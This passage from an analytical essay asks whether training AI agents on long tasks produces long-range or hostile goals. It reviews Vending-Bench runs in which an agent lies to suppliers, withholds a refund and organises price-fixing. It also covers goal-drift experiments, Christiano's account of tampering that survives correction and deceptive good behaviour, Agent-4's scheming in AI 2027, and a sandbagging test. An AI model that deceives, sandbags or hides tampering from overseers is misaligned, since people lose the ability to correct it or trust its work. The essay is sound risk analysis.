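Tests that follow a single agent through a long run address the sceptic's doubt more directly. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, puts an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine with $500 in the bank and a $2 daily fee. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. Each step is easy, but it is hard to keep acting sensibly over a run that can exceed 20 million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes.

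The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended its five runs with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. Every model failed in some runs. Typically an agent misread a delivery date, concluded something had gone badly wrong, and never resumed work. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, saw that the simulation was still charging the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime.

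The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the agent's context filled up, so Backlund and Petersson doubted that a shortage of memory caused them. The agents also had notebooks and searchable files. The agents seem to have misunderstood their situation and then reasoned from that misunderstanding.

Later models rarely collapse like this. In November 2025, Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version in which the agent runs the business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led at first with a final balance of about $5,500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000.

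The instructions told Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Andon Labs found that it promised a customer a refund and didn't pay it, lied to suppliers to get lower prices, and organised price-fixing when it shared a market with other agents. It kept pursuing its goal over thousands of messages and found dishonest ways to do so, which is evidence against the idea that agents inevitably lose track of their goals over a long run. But the agent could read the goal in its instructions at every step, and a simulated year takes far less than a year to run.

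### Losing track and losing a goal

The early Vending-Bench failures show agents losing track of a task. An agent that mistakenly believes its order has arrived may still be trying to make a profit. An agent loses its goal when it understands the situation but no longer aims at the same result, for example when it knows what stock it has but has stopped trying to sell it.

Better memory can keep an AI system from losing track during a long task. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, an agent enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and must work out the rules and the objective. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7% when the standard test deleted that reasoning after every move, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Many failures on long tasks may likewise come from poor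 record-keeping, which developers can fix without changing the model's goals.

A hostile AI could often recover from losing track of its progress, because a new instance could work out from the company's records where things stood. It would also have a motive to recover, since it would still want the result, whereas an agent whose goal had changed would have no such motive. Self-checking might rescue an agent from the constant hazard in ordinary work, but it would not restore the old goal unless the agent still cared about that goal or had left instructions that it would later obey.

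### Experiments on goal drift

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested directly whether agents' goals change. Each agent traded simulated stocks. Its opening instructions gave it a goal, and it then came under pressure to pursue a competing one. In the harder versions, the agent temporarily worked towards a different goal for a long stretch, then had to return to the original. The researchers counted as drift both actions that served the wrong goal and failures to act for the right one.

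All the models drifted from their goals to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra prompting to help it remember its goal, kept to it almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, in the hardest setting. Drift grew as the context got longer, apparently because the agents increasingly copied the pattern of their own earlier actions. For example, an agent that had bought a certain kind of share fifty times tended to buy it again, regardless of its current instructions.

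Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the trading experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), and these mostly resisted the pressure that had made older models drift. But when the researchers started them partway through a run, with a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, many continued the drift. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

That result matters when one model replaces another during a buildout. The new model inherits its predecessor's records, which can cause it to drift from its goal. A hostile aim might spread this way if the records contained an earlier system's actions in service of it. Ordinary records could also weaken such an aim. Five years of logs from a well-run power station would consist almost entirely of helpful behaviour, and a model inclined to continue the pattern would go on being helpful.

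However, these experiments study goals that researchers wrote into an agent's instructions. The aim in a treacherous-turn story usually comes from training, and trained dispositions may be more stable. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo and colleagues gave coding agents instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, which developers train models to respect. The agents drifted towards these trained values, breaking their instructions more often when the instructions opposed the values than when they supported them. Pressure from the surroundings and a longer history both made this drift more likely.

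A hostile aim that came from training might survive, and even reassert itself, in runs where an assigned goal would fade, and each new instance would start with it. An aim that existed only in an agent's notes could fade as an assigned goal does. It would also have to survive every handover between instances, and any person or system that edited the notes could change it.

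## Demand for AI that runs long projects

Agents' growing ability to finish long tasks matters to the buildout story only if companies choose to use it. According to the counter-reply, they will, because buyers will prefer AI that can run a long project alone.

### What a human check costs

Suppose a gear maker asks an agent to redesign a production line, a job that would take an engineer 40 hours and takes the agent ten. Each time the agent stops for approval, an engineer takes half an hour to respond, including ten minutes to remember where the job stood. If the agent stops 40 times, the job takes 30 hours, and the engineer spends nearly seven of them refreshing her memory. If it stops five times, the job takes twelve and a half hours, and she spends 50 minutes doing so. A competitor that lets its agent work for longer stretches can promise earlier delivery, and the gear maker must do the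 same or risk losing orders.

If the engineer reviews the AI's work daily instead of hourly, the company's spending on her wages may fall by a smaller proportion than the number of checks, because each check takes longer. To save most of her time, the company must let her review a smaller share of the work.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that companies will do this. The first widely used AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which people could check in seconds. Longer tasks with higher stakes are harder to check, and people's time doesn't get cheaper as computing does. The economists expect checking to become the main limit on growth, but they don't expect companies to stop at that limit. A company that deploys unchecked agents keeps the profit while other people bear much of the risk, so each company can have a reason to go ahead.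 The model is theoretical, and it supports the counter-reply's mechanism but doesn't measure how strong that mechanism is.

### The race to automate

Cotra expects the mechanism to be especially strong in the AI industry. She forecasts that AI companies, chip plants and equipment makers will race to automate their own work, partly because the industry is not a heavily regulated consumer business and its managers like new technology. An AI company whose suppliers were slow to automate could try to take over that part of the work. She also expects companies to have installed earlier AI systems throughout the supply chain by then, which would make it quick to switch to newer ones.

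These reasons apply less to the rest of a buildout. Utilities and mines often face strict regulation, and an AI company can't easily replace a national grid. Demand for AI that runs long projects could therefore be strong in laboratories and chip design years before it is in power stations.

The laboratories' plans fit Cotra's forecast. Automating AI research is a major goal for the companies developing AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The board member, Paul Christiano, also pointed to the risks of not using powerful AI while other companies and countries do. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that the company's models increasingly help to develop their successors. He also promised to keep human oversight of the process because of the danger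 of losing control, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

That promise may be hard to keep in a useful form. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become so hard to follow that people will have to rely on AI to review other AI. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because the reviewing system may share the blind spots of the system it reviews.

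Smaller companies also want agents that can work for longer. Advitya Chhabra's start-up, Proper Motion, studies records of agents' mistakes. According to IBTimes UK's *Advitya Chhabra Is Working on the Problem AI Agents Keep Repeating*, Chhabra considers how to get agents to work for 10 or 12 hours without human help one of the field's main technical questions.

The evidence about robot makers is much thinner. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder predicts that engineers will train robots much as they train language models, first by imitating a huge number of examples and then by trial and reward in simulation. That could make robots far more capable, but the prediction doesn't cover how long owners will leave robots unsupervised. Ege Erdil, who debated Daniel Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), expects AI in 2027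 to control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. A laundry robot needs a task horizon of only minutes, even if its owner wants it to run all day, because it can repeat a short job.

### The cost of a long run

Long runs are expensive partly because an agent's context grows as it works. If each step adds the same amount of text and the model processes the whole record every time, doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the processing. Developers can reduce this by reusing earlier computation or replacing old material with summaries, but a summary may omit something the agent later needs.

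The second reason is that errors accumulate, and a failed run has to start again. Toby Ord's half-life formula assumed that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. Gus Hamilton's later analysis of METR's data suggests that the risk falls as the agent progresses, and Ord thinks Hamilton is probably right. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t becomes

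P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's formula. The lower κ is, the faster the risk falls during a task. Hamilton estimates κ at about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people, but these estimates come from few models and are very uncertain.

An analysis of agent economics from early 2026 adds prices to this formula. It assumes a skilled person costs $150 an hour. For every hour the job would take that person, an agent uses $17.60 of computing and a reviewer spends twelve minutes checking the result, which costs another $30. If the attempt fails, the agent starts again and the reviewer must check the new attempt too.

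The table applies these prices to an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a κ of 0.7. The last column shows the case where the job is split into ten-hour pieces and only the pieces that fail are repeated.

| Length of job | Cost of a person | Cost as one long run | Cost in ten-hour pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $3,800 | $2,500 |
| 80 hours | $12,000 | $11,700 | $5,000 |
| 160 hours | $24,000 | $47,400 | $9,900 |

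Dividing a job into bounded tasks is cheaper at every length in the table, and the difference grows quickly as jobs get longer. The 160-hour job costs twice as much as a person if one agent does it in a single run, but less than half as much if the company divides it up. The table leaves out the cost of coordinating the pieces and assumes that reviewers catch every failure.

The saving comes from the checks between the pieces. If eight new agents each did ten hours of an 80-hour job without checks in between, they would all succeed only 12% of the time, compared with 32% for one agent working straight through. This is because each new agent would have to get through the risky early part of its task.

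Reviewing makes up about 63% of the cost at these prices, and 45% to 70% under other plausible assumptions. Even if computing were free, doing the 80-hour job in one run would cost $7,400. More reliable agents therefore do much more than cheaper chips to make long runs affordable.

Agents have become more reliable faster than the analysis predicted. It forecast a 40-hour horizon for November 2027, but METR measured roughly that level a year early. After another four doublings, which would take about 14 months at METR's latest rate, dividing an 80-hour job into pieces would save only about $520, compared with $6,800 now. A company in a hurry might pay that much to avoid seven extra handovers, so the economic case for short tasks may not last long.

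### When companies skip the checks

The same analysis finds that a company earns more on each job if it stops paying people to review the work. But customers leave if they keep receiving bad work, and agents work so fast that this may happen within months. In the analysis's simplified simulation, a company that keeps reviewing eventually earns more in total than one that stops, even when customers are slow to leave.

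Market pressure corrects AI failures poorly in a robot economy. A utility may order one power station in a decade, so it can't learn from dozens of small failures and switch supplier. Companies that use agents on their own research have no outside customers to complain about the results. Customers can also only punish failures they notice. An AI reviewer might catch enough obvious mistakes to keep them satisfied while missing a hidden change to a control system.

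Liability can favour small steps if the law makes the company that deploys an agent pay for the damage it causes. An engineer can inspect the foundations of a power station and sign for them, and an insurer can estimate what a mistake would cost. Neither can easily do the same for seven years of decisions by one AI system. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to make money by guaranteeing the results of AI work, and a guarantor would have good reason to insist on inspections. But they also call for laws that make companies bear the cost of rare disasters, since careless companies could otherwise undercut careful ones. Governments would therefore have to create part of the pressure from liability.

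### What learning on the job would change

The reassuring result in the agent-economics analysis may not hold for future models, because the analysis attributes κ to how current models work. A person who spends two weeks on a project learns which approaches fail and becomes less likely to make mistakes, but an agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so its only record of the project is in its context and notes. *Continual learning*, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills from experience after training, could bring an agent's κ closer to a person's.

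The effect would be largest on very long tasks. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete a 2,000-hour task, about a year of work, roughly once in 45,000 attempts if κ is 0.7 and about once in 19 if κ is 0.37. Both figures come from extrapolating the formula far beyond the data, but they show why the analysis says its safety margin depends on the absence of continual learning.

A lower κ would not by itself make one long run cheaper than checked pieces. At a κ of 0.37, the 160-hour job would cost about $24,200 as a single run and $11,500 in pieces. The calculation omits the stronger reason for companies to change, which is that an agent that had learned how a chip plant works would be expensive to replace with a new one every ten hours. Companies could keep that agent and still check its work every week, as they do with employees. Continual learning would create demand for AI that persists,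 but some of the demand for checks would remain.

### The dispute over memory

1a3orn's criticism of *AI 2027* implies that demand for AI that runs long projects will be weak. 1a3orn doubts that developers need to join contexts, and argued in 2025 that they would want to avoid it. A model that learns constantly has different abilities from one week to the next, so an engineer looking for the cause of a fault can't reproduce the behaviour that led to it. Training a model to do one task better can also make it worse at another. Even a new entry in a searchable memory can push a more useful one out of the results. An instance that starts afresh avoids these problems, and its owner can restart it at will.

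Critics answered that a company could save earlier versions of a model and return to them, as programmers do with software. They also thought memory was more valuable than 1a3orn allowed. In their view, AI does well on tasks that need little history, while much paid work depends on knowing what happened last month. Cotra similarly attributes agents' weakness on open-ended, long-term projects partly to poor learning on the job and inflexible long-term memory. Another reply was that the wish to win the race would outweigh the inconvenience, at least for the AI that does a company's most important research.

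The critics have the better argument about value. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, which shows how much even a short memory can help. The lack of memory causes problems in offices too. Companies have to guide their models repeatedly, as though they were new employees, which leads to more supervision, errors and computing, according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026).

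But memory could be valuable without producing one continuous AI. 1a3orn expected that if continual learning arrived, developers might add separate layers of skills to a model for different uses. One critic agreed that teams and projects would probably have their own memories, but thought the most competitive systems would also share a large common store and update one another often. That common store would help a unified planner much more than separate layers would, since with separate layers a gear maker's agent would learn about gears and a utility's agent about turbines.

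### Continual learning in late 2026

The main technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training a neural network on new material damages what it learned before. Developers usually avoid this by retraining the model on old and new material together, which is slow and expensive, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Researchers have experimented with alternatives for decades, but in early 2026 Transformer described the resulting models as nowhere near the scale of a consumer product.

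Experts disagree about how close a solution is. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, listed continual learning and memory among the problems still to solve, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In October, he nonetheless shortened his forecast for AGI to two or three years, partly because of progress with autonomous agents. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by trial and reward, has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in a model's weights may be closer than most people assume.

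Baseten (2026), which sells tools for running AI models, is more doubtful. It argues that the proposed methods all face the same trade-off, because changing what a general model has learned can disrupt the parts that rely on it. Baseten expects this to push companies towards narrow expert models. It has a commercial interest in that outcome, while Sutton has a commercial interest in the opposite one.

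Companies are meanwhile paying for partial substitutes. Proper Motion uses records of past mistakes to improve mainly the software around a model, so that the agent gets the right information sooner next time. Devotion AI Labs is developing a second model that learns how an organisation works and rewrites requests to the main one. Mark Girolami, Devotion's chief scientist, thinks models fail to learn from an organisation's experience mainly because of how people design and deploy them, and not necessarily because of a basic limit of the technology.

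Trajectory goes further by changing the model's weights. Its platform collects data on how well a customer's model performs and uses the data to retrain it automatically. Inc. Russia reports that the 18-person company raised $45 million at a $300 million valuation, and that its customers include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey. The founders insist on keeping people in control of the training, which they say makes their approach safer than unsupervised self-improvement.

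1a3orn's remark in 2025 that nobody was working on anything like a continuously learning AI is therefore out of date. The prediction about separate layers has been more accurate. Trajectory's customers each train their own version of a model on their own work, so what a law firm's model learns doesn't automatically reach a bank's. This is evidence of strong demand for AI that remembers, but so far the products have mostly kept each customer's learning separate.

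### Breeding for usefulness

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler expects growing demand for AI with memory, including lasting models of the world, skills that build up over time and understanding that carries over from one job to another. He denies that any of this requires a lasting self that wants to survive, and doubts that such a self would be useful.

His argument starts from a difference between evolution and AI development. Evolution favoured abilities that helped animals survive long enough to reproduce, whereas developers choose weights, designs and training methods according to how well the resulting system does its work. Developers can start the system when they need it and copy it whenever they like, so it can be useful without trying to preserve itself.

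Drexler compares this with breeding domestic animals. People bred dogs for work and companionship, cattle for docility and milk, and horses for strength and trainability. Many of these traits would be a handicap in the wild. A modern dairy cow gives far more milk than her ancestors but depends on human care. If buyers select AI in the same way, Drexler expects them to get systems that are good at pleasing people. He also worries that such systems can please users while damaging their judgement, as social media feeds that maximise attention already do.

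The comparison with cattle breeding is a good reply to the claim that competition must give AI a survival instinct, but it is less reassuring about treachery. A farmer can measure a cow's milk and see whether she kicks, and no cow fakes good behaviour for years because she understands how the farmer chooses which calves to keep. Buyers of AI also select on behaviour, and a patient hostile system would behave as they wished. Selecting for usefulness would remove openly disobedient systems but could leave a hidden aim untouched.

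Farmers also never bred cattle to manage the farm, whereas a company that wants AI to finish building a chip plant will favour systems that overcome obstacles, find extra resources and carry on when a supplier fails. These habits are useful within the project, but they are closer than docility to the behaviour of a power-seeking agent.

### Long jobs and long-range goals

The evidence suggests that demand is growing for AI that can carry out long tasks. Companies save time when an agent needs fewer checks, the leading laboratories want to automate research, and investors are paying for better memory. It is still unclear how strong that demand is outside software and research, and for now the cost of failed runs favours dividing up the work.

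Buyers want AI that can run long projects, but they don't ask for AI with goals that extend far beyond those projects. For example, a chipmaker that hires an AI system to equip a new plant over 18 months wants it to remember every design change, order machines early and keep to the budget. The chipmaker also wants the system to accept a new plan if demand for chips falls, and to hand over the plant when the work is finished. A system that cared how people used the plant in 2050 would be no better at any of this, and might resist the change of plan.

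A job with no end date comes closest to being an exception. A utility might tell an AI system to keep a power station running profitably, which would require planning maintenance over the next thirty years. Even then, the utility would want the option to sell the station, close it or switch to a cheaper system. It would be paying for a system that served its current aims for as long as the job lasted, not one that would defend an aim against its owner's wishes.

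But buyers can't inspect a system's goals directly. If two systems equip the plant equally well, and one also has its own goals for the plant, the chipmaker has no reason to prefer the one that doesn't. Demand for long projects could therefore spread long-range goals that nobody wanted, but only if training had already produced them.

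## Whether training on long tasks produces long-range goals

The reply to the sceptic still needs an explanation of how training an AI on long tasks could make it care about what happens years after those tasks end.

### Wanting as the removal of obstacles

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that two apparent shortcomings of AI systems at the time were the same one: they could not carry out large, novel engineering projects, and they did not seem to want anything. Soares uses "want" only to describe behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it keeps steering towards it whatever gets in the way. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but the word would start to fit if the blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

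His argument runs as follows:

1. Large projects meet obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. A system that wandered off to a new target at each obstacle would not finish, so a system that reliably finishes must keep returning to the same target.
3. Returning to a target despite obstacles is what wanting means in the behavioural sense.
4. The target need not be the one that developers trained for or asked for.
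5. Such a system would treat people who tried to shut it down as another obstacle.

Soares supports the fourth step mainly with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, and later they invented birth control. He acknowledges giving even less argument for this step than for the earlier ones.

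In Soares's sense, the chipmaker's system wants its plant finished if it replaces a supplier that fails during the 18-month job of equipping the plant and still finishes on time. He thought this part of the argument almost tautological, and it is hard to dispute. But the want could end at the handover. The first three steps give the system a goal that lasts as long as its job, and only the fourth could give it one that lasts longer.

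### Long-run ends without a lasting want

Paul Christiano objected that a system can be very good at working out which action would produce the most of something without being attached to that thing. Someone could ask it about profits on Monday and safety on Tuesday, and it would serve each aim equally well. People would control what it wanted by changing the request. Arguments about AI risk depend on the system wanting something in a way that people cannot easily control or test, so Christiano thought Soares's case got much of its force from switching between two meanings of "want".

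A chess program, for example, chooses moves that lead towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but it does nothing to stop its opponent from tipping over the board.

One defence of Soares was that real projects are too unpredictable for a system to plan in full and then leave to others. A biologist cannot write out in advance every experiment and a response to every possible result, so something has to keep thinking as the results arrive. A critic answered that people could ask the system for the best next action after each result. The aim then stays with the people, or with the software that sends the question, and the system needs it only while it answers.

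Companies pursue long-term goals in much the same way. A mining firm can follow a thirty-year plan through employees who each stay for three years and care mainly about their pay. Another participant described a pie-making business that forms when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without ever coming to protect pie-making as a goal. A reply pointed out that the owner's desire for money lasts throughout. The board's desire for cheap electricity plays the same role in the example of the power station built in stages.

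*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, supports this separation. It reports that the software around a model often limits the length of the tasks an agent can complete more than the model itself does. A company that improves this software can enable an agent to complete longer tasks without changing the model's weights, and so without changing any goals stored in them.

An organisation can still be dangerous when none of its members wants what it does. If software repeatedly prompts a model for the next step towards some aim, the two together may overcome obstacles as persistently as Soares fears. Their owners would also have a reason to give the system more freedom as the obstacles got harder. But the aim would be written in the software in plain words, so people could read and change it, unless AI systems had taken over that software too.

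### How corrections could lengthen an AI's goals

In a 2022 reply to Barak and Edelman, Christiano described two ways for short tasks to produce long-range goals. Barak and Edelman had argued that an AI trained on short tasks has no reason to lose reward on one task to gain more on later ones. Their example was GPT-3, which learned to predict one fragment of text at a time. Once a text has repeated "blah" ten times, the next "blah" is easy to predict. A model that cared about its total score might therefore accept a few bad predictions to start such a run, but GPT-3 doesn't.

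Christiano's first mechanism begins with a short-sighted system of this kind and makes it far-sighted by correcting it:

1. A company has an AI write software. It can judge the work by reading the code and the AI's explanation, or by running the code and measuring what happens in the first hour. Measuring tends to work better, especially when the AI's decisions are hard to evaluate on paper.
2. Rewards for good measurements also reward tampering with them. The AI might write code that hides faults in the logs or fakes reports from users.
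3. Weeks later, the company discovers the tampering, perhaps by talking to users directly or by noticing that they haven't come back.
4. It labels the tampering as bad behaviour and trains the AI on those examples.
5. The AI may learn not to tamper. Or it may learn not to tamper in any way that the company will catch later, and then it has a goal that extends weeks beyond the task.

In the second case, the conflict continues on a longer timescale. If the company investigates for months, the AI learns to consider what people will find within months. Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data instead of the general pattern. Eventually the only failures left would be those that people could not correct, for example because AI systems had permanently taken power from them.

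He imagines a population in which 5% of AIs have long-term goals and 95% have short-term goals. If the short-sighted AIs tamper whenever they can, late penalties will favour the 5%. His example leaves out AIs that are simply honest, and adding them changes the result. Suppose 90% are short-sighted tamperers, 5% are honest and 5% are far-sighted schemers, and each round of penalties halves the tamperers' weight relative to the others.

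| Rounds of late penalties | Short-sighted tamperers | Honest AIs | Far-sighted schemers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22% | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 1% | 50% | 50% |

The penalties remove the tamperers but don't separate the honest AIs from the schemers, because the developers catch neither group tampering. The outcome therefore depends on the initial ratio of honest AIs to schemers, which in practice means whether training more easily produces honesty or long-range scheming. Christiano's mechanism explains how scheming could survive correction, but it doesn't determine that ratio.

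In 2022 he "wildly" guessed a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem early enough to matter, if developers kept using roughly the same methods. That figure covers only serious tampering, which is just part of the route to a far-sighted AI.

Edelman replied that the mechanism requires people to ignore the problem Christiano describes. An AI would have to hide its tampering almost every time, because otherwise people would discover some of the damage and become alarmed. Companies would also suffer much of the harm themselves, as they do when they employ a dishonest engineer, so they would pay to prevent it. He contrasted this with climate change, where nearly all of the harm polluters cause falls on others.

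Another participant expected society to bear most of the harm after all. Retraining easily makes a visible failure disappear, whether or not it changes the AI's goal, so each company has a reason to retrain and move on. The participant compared this with the overuse of antibiotics, which cures each patient quickly but breeds resistant bacteria that harm everyone. Christiano agreed with Edelman that tampering would probably hurt a company's profits, but he thought developers could quickly train away any problem common enough to do so, and he was worried about that quick fix.

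Barak suggested that developers could avoid the problem by not training AI systems further after deployment. Separate systems would propose features, write code and test it, each with a target that people could measure and understand. Christiano liked this division of labour but noted that if people found a problem later and trained on it, they would directly introduce longer-term goals. It has also become harder to rely on developers not retraining deployed systems, since Trajectory already sells automatic retraining based on how well a customer's model performs.

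Penalties for tampering found six months later directly teach a model to look six months ahead. But few models stay in service for even two years, which limits this mechanism in the buildout story. A developer could not penalise a model for what people discovered in the fifth year after its work, though the developer could put that discovery into a successor's training. Otherwise the model would have to generalise from "they will not find out this year" to "they will never find out". It plausibly could, but training would not have rewarded that generalisation.

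### Good behaviour in the service of any goal

Christiano's second mechanism doesn't require tampering. Suppose training happens to leave a model with an arbitrary long-term goal, such as having as many bridges as possible in 2100. The model understands that training changes models that score badly, so it tries to score well in order to be deployed with its goal intact.

Nearly any long-term goal would lead a model to score well, provided it sees that a bad score threatens that goal. This doesn't require the model to be good at long-range planning. Among short-term goals, only something close to "score well on this task" would produce the same scores. Behavioural tests cannot push training back towards short-term goals, because models with either kind of goal pass.

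A kind of goal isn't likely just because there are many possible goals of that kind. There are far more ways to shelve a library's books out of alphabetical order than in it, but librarians reliably shelve them alphabetically. Christiano did not rely on counting alone, and called it a messy empirical question which kind of goal training would produce. He gave about a 25% chance that this would both become a serious problem soon enough to matter and resist simple fixes. He put the overall chance of AI takeover at 10% to 20%.

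Edelman found the mechanism plausible but speculative, and gave several reasons why training might avoid it. Edelman expected a model with a distant goal to do worse than one that cares directly about the task, because it has to work out how to score well by reasoning within each episode, while the other improves through training on a huge number of episodes. Developers might also favour models that use less computation, which would put a model that needs this extra reasoning at a disadvantage. And if a model stored its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it, developers might be able to discourage long-term goals directly.

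He also argued that the mechanism would have to operate almost every time to refute his and Barak's position. Christiano agreed that the situation would be much better if it operated only some of the time, and he thought this more likely, especially if developers tried to prevent deception. But developers might still be unable to tell deceptive models from the rest. If they also rejected models that tampered with measurements, because those models were useless in practice, they could end up selecting the deceptive ones, and the first mechanism would then contribute to the second.

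If training produces long-range goals only some of the time, the risk depends on how many developers' models must acquire them. Suppose there are three developers, each with an independent one-in-four chance of producing a far-sighted schemer. The chance that at least one does is 58%, but the chance that all three do is under 2%. A story with one dominant company requires only that company's model to go wrong, while a story in which rival AIs conspire requires several to. Similar training methods would make the failures less independent and so raise the chance of all three.

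### From seeking reward to lasting drives

Also in 2022, Cotra described how ordinary commercial training might lead to a takeover if the developer took no specific precautions. Her imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex to do many kinds of computer work by rewarding it when people judge the results to be good. People sometimes judge wrongly, so Alex occasionally gets more reward by deceiving them than by being honest. As it comes to understand how training works, it learns to do whatever gets the most reward, which includes appearing safe.

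Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work on research, which soon moves too fast for people to follow. Until then, Alex has behaved well because people could penalise it. If the copies could seize control, they could stop anyone from penalising them again. Alex does not need a secret goal for the distant future during training to want this, but it does need to generalise from wanting reward on the present task to wanting to secure reward, or whatever else it has come to value, in a situation unlike any in training.

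In *AI 2027*, the drive for influence develops from the personality that OpenBrain meant to give its model. The company first trains Agent-3 to be helpful, harmless and honest, and this works. Agency training, which teaches the model to complete tasks independently, then distorts these traits. The model's idea of honesty narrows until a convenient phrase no longer counts as a lie. Its priorities also shift, so that lying becomes acceptable when a task requires it.

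Agent-3 does not scheme, however. It is "keeping its head down and doing its job" and gives little thought to its long-term goals. *AI 2027* compares this to the way many people live. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets far more training, mostly on long tasks. It ends up with drives to write working code and budget its computing power, and with less explicit drives to gain knowledge and power. Copies of Agent-4 working together understand that their goals differ from OpenBrain's, and they plan accordingly.

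This account draws on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the leading informal argument for this idea nor the mathematical theorems establish a version strong enough to support fears of an existential catastrophe. A weaker version is enough for *AI 2027*, which requires only that OpenBrain's particular tasks reward gathering resources often enough for a habit to form. But it still has to explain why a habit that helps with research tasks would become a desire for power over the world.

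A drive for resources also doesn't make an agent patient. A model that liked acquiring things might take them as soon as it could. To behave well for years, it would have to reason about its drives and decide that waiting would satisfy them better. Agent-4 does this, unlike Agent-3, and the scenario attributes the change to more and better training without identifying what about that training causes it.

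### What current models want after a task

1a3orn thinks current models show little sign of long-range goals. If a model liked completing tasks in a strategic sense, it would try to get more of them, by asking its users for further work or manoeuvring itself into situations where there was more to do. 1a3orn sees no such behaviour. Models try to carry out the instruction they are given and, apart from a few exceptions such as Claude 3 Opus, care very little about anything else. 1a3orn expects this to continue because it makes them useful.

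*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) similarly describes agents in use as acting and then stopping until the person who gave them the task decides to start them again. This is partly because of how companies set agents up. An agent that cannot start itself has few opportunities to seek more work, so its failure to do so is only modest evidence about its goals.

A researcher who evaluates models for scheming disagreed with 1a3orn, citing experiments on OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately got arithmetic problems wrong after the evaluation group Apollo Research gave it a document stating that developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored above 50%.

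That behaviour could have an innocent explanation, such as the model reading the document as an instruction to do badly or misunderstanding the task. Researchers check such explanations with ablations, in which they remove or change one feature of a test at a time and see whether the behaviour goes away. For instance, they might delete the warning or reword the instructions. The evaluator said his team had done this systematically, and that neither instruction-following nor confusion was enough to explain the results. Models would also give up reward within an episode for the sake of what came after it.

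If that is right, some models already have beyond-episode goals in the strict sense, and 1a3orn's description is too simple. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in 2024, when agents could not do anything close to a week's work, so training on very long tasks is evidently not necessary for such goals. However, a model that protects its abilities from a threat it has just read about may have no plans for next year. The test document described the threat and how to avoid it, whereas a hostile planner would have to keep its aim in mind through years of work without any reminder of it.

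*SchemeArena* (2026) found that agents misbehaved covertly much more often when researchers gave them an explicit long-term goal. A hostile long-range goal could therefore come from whoever writes an agent's instructions, including another AI, even if the agent's training did not produce one.

The evaluator asked 1a3orn whether models would start to care about more distant outcomes as developers trained them on longer tasks. A model that works on one project for several weeks has to consider what will happen weeks ahead, he argued, and it would be surprising if it learned no lasting habits from that.

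### Longer tasks and heavier training

Some studies partly answer his question. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares versions of an agent trained on example runs of different lengths, labelled from 4K to 16K. The 4K version tended to give up too soon. The 16K version recovered best from setbacks, but it also kept working on problems it had already solved.

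On one task, the 8K version succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds of action. The 16K version succeeded in three and averaged 23 rounds. On another task, the 16K version often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then either corrected the flaw over and over or broke the program while trying to fix it.

Training on longer runs therefore produced a general habit of persisting beyond what the task required. This gives some support to Soares, who expected long tasks to produce agents that stubbornly keep going. But the 16K version was still working on its assigned task, and nothing suggests that it had a goal for the program that extended past the end of the run.

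*Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) presents a training method that extends an agent's concerns more directly. The agent works on a question through a series of separate contexts, carrying only its notes from each one to the next. All the contexts share one reward that depends on the final result, so an early context earns reward for helping a later one succeed.

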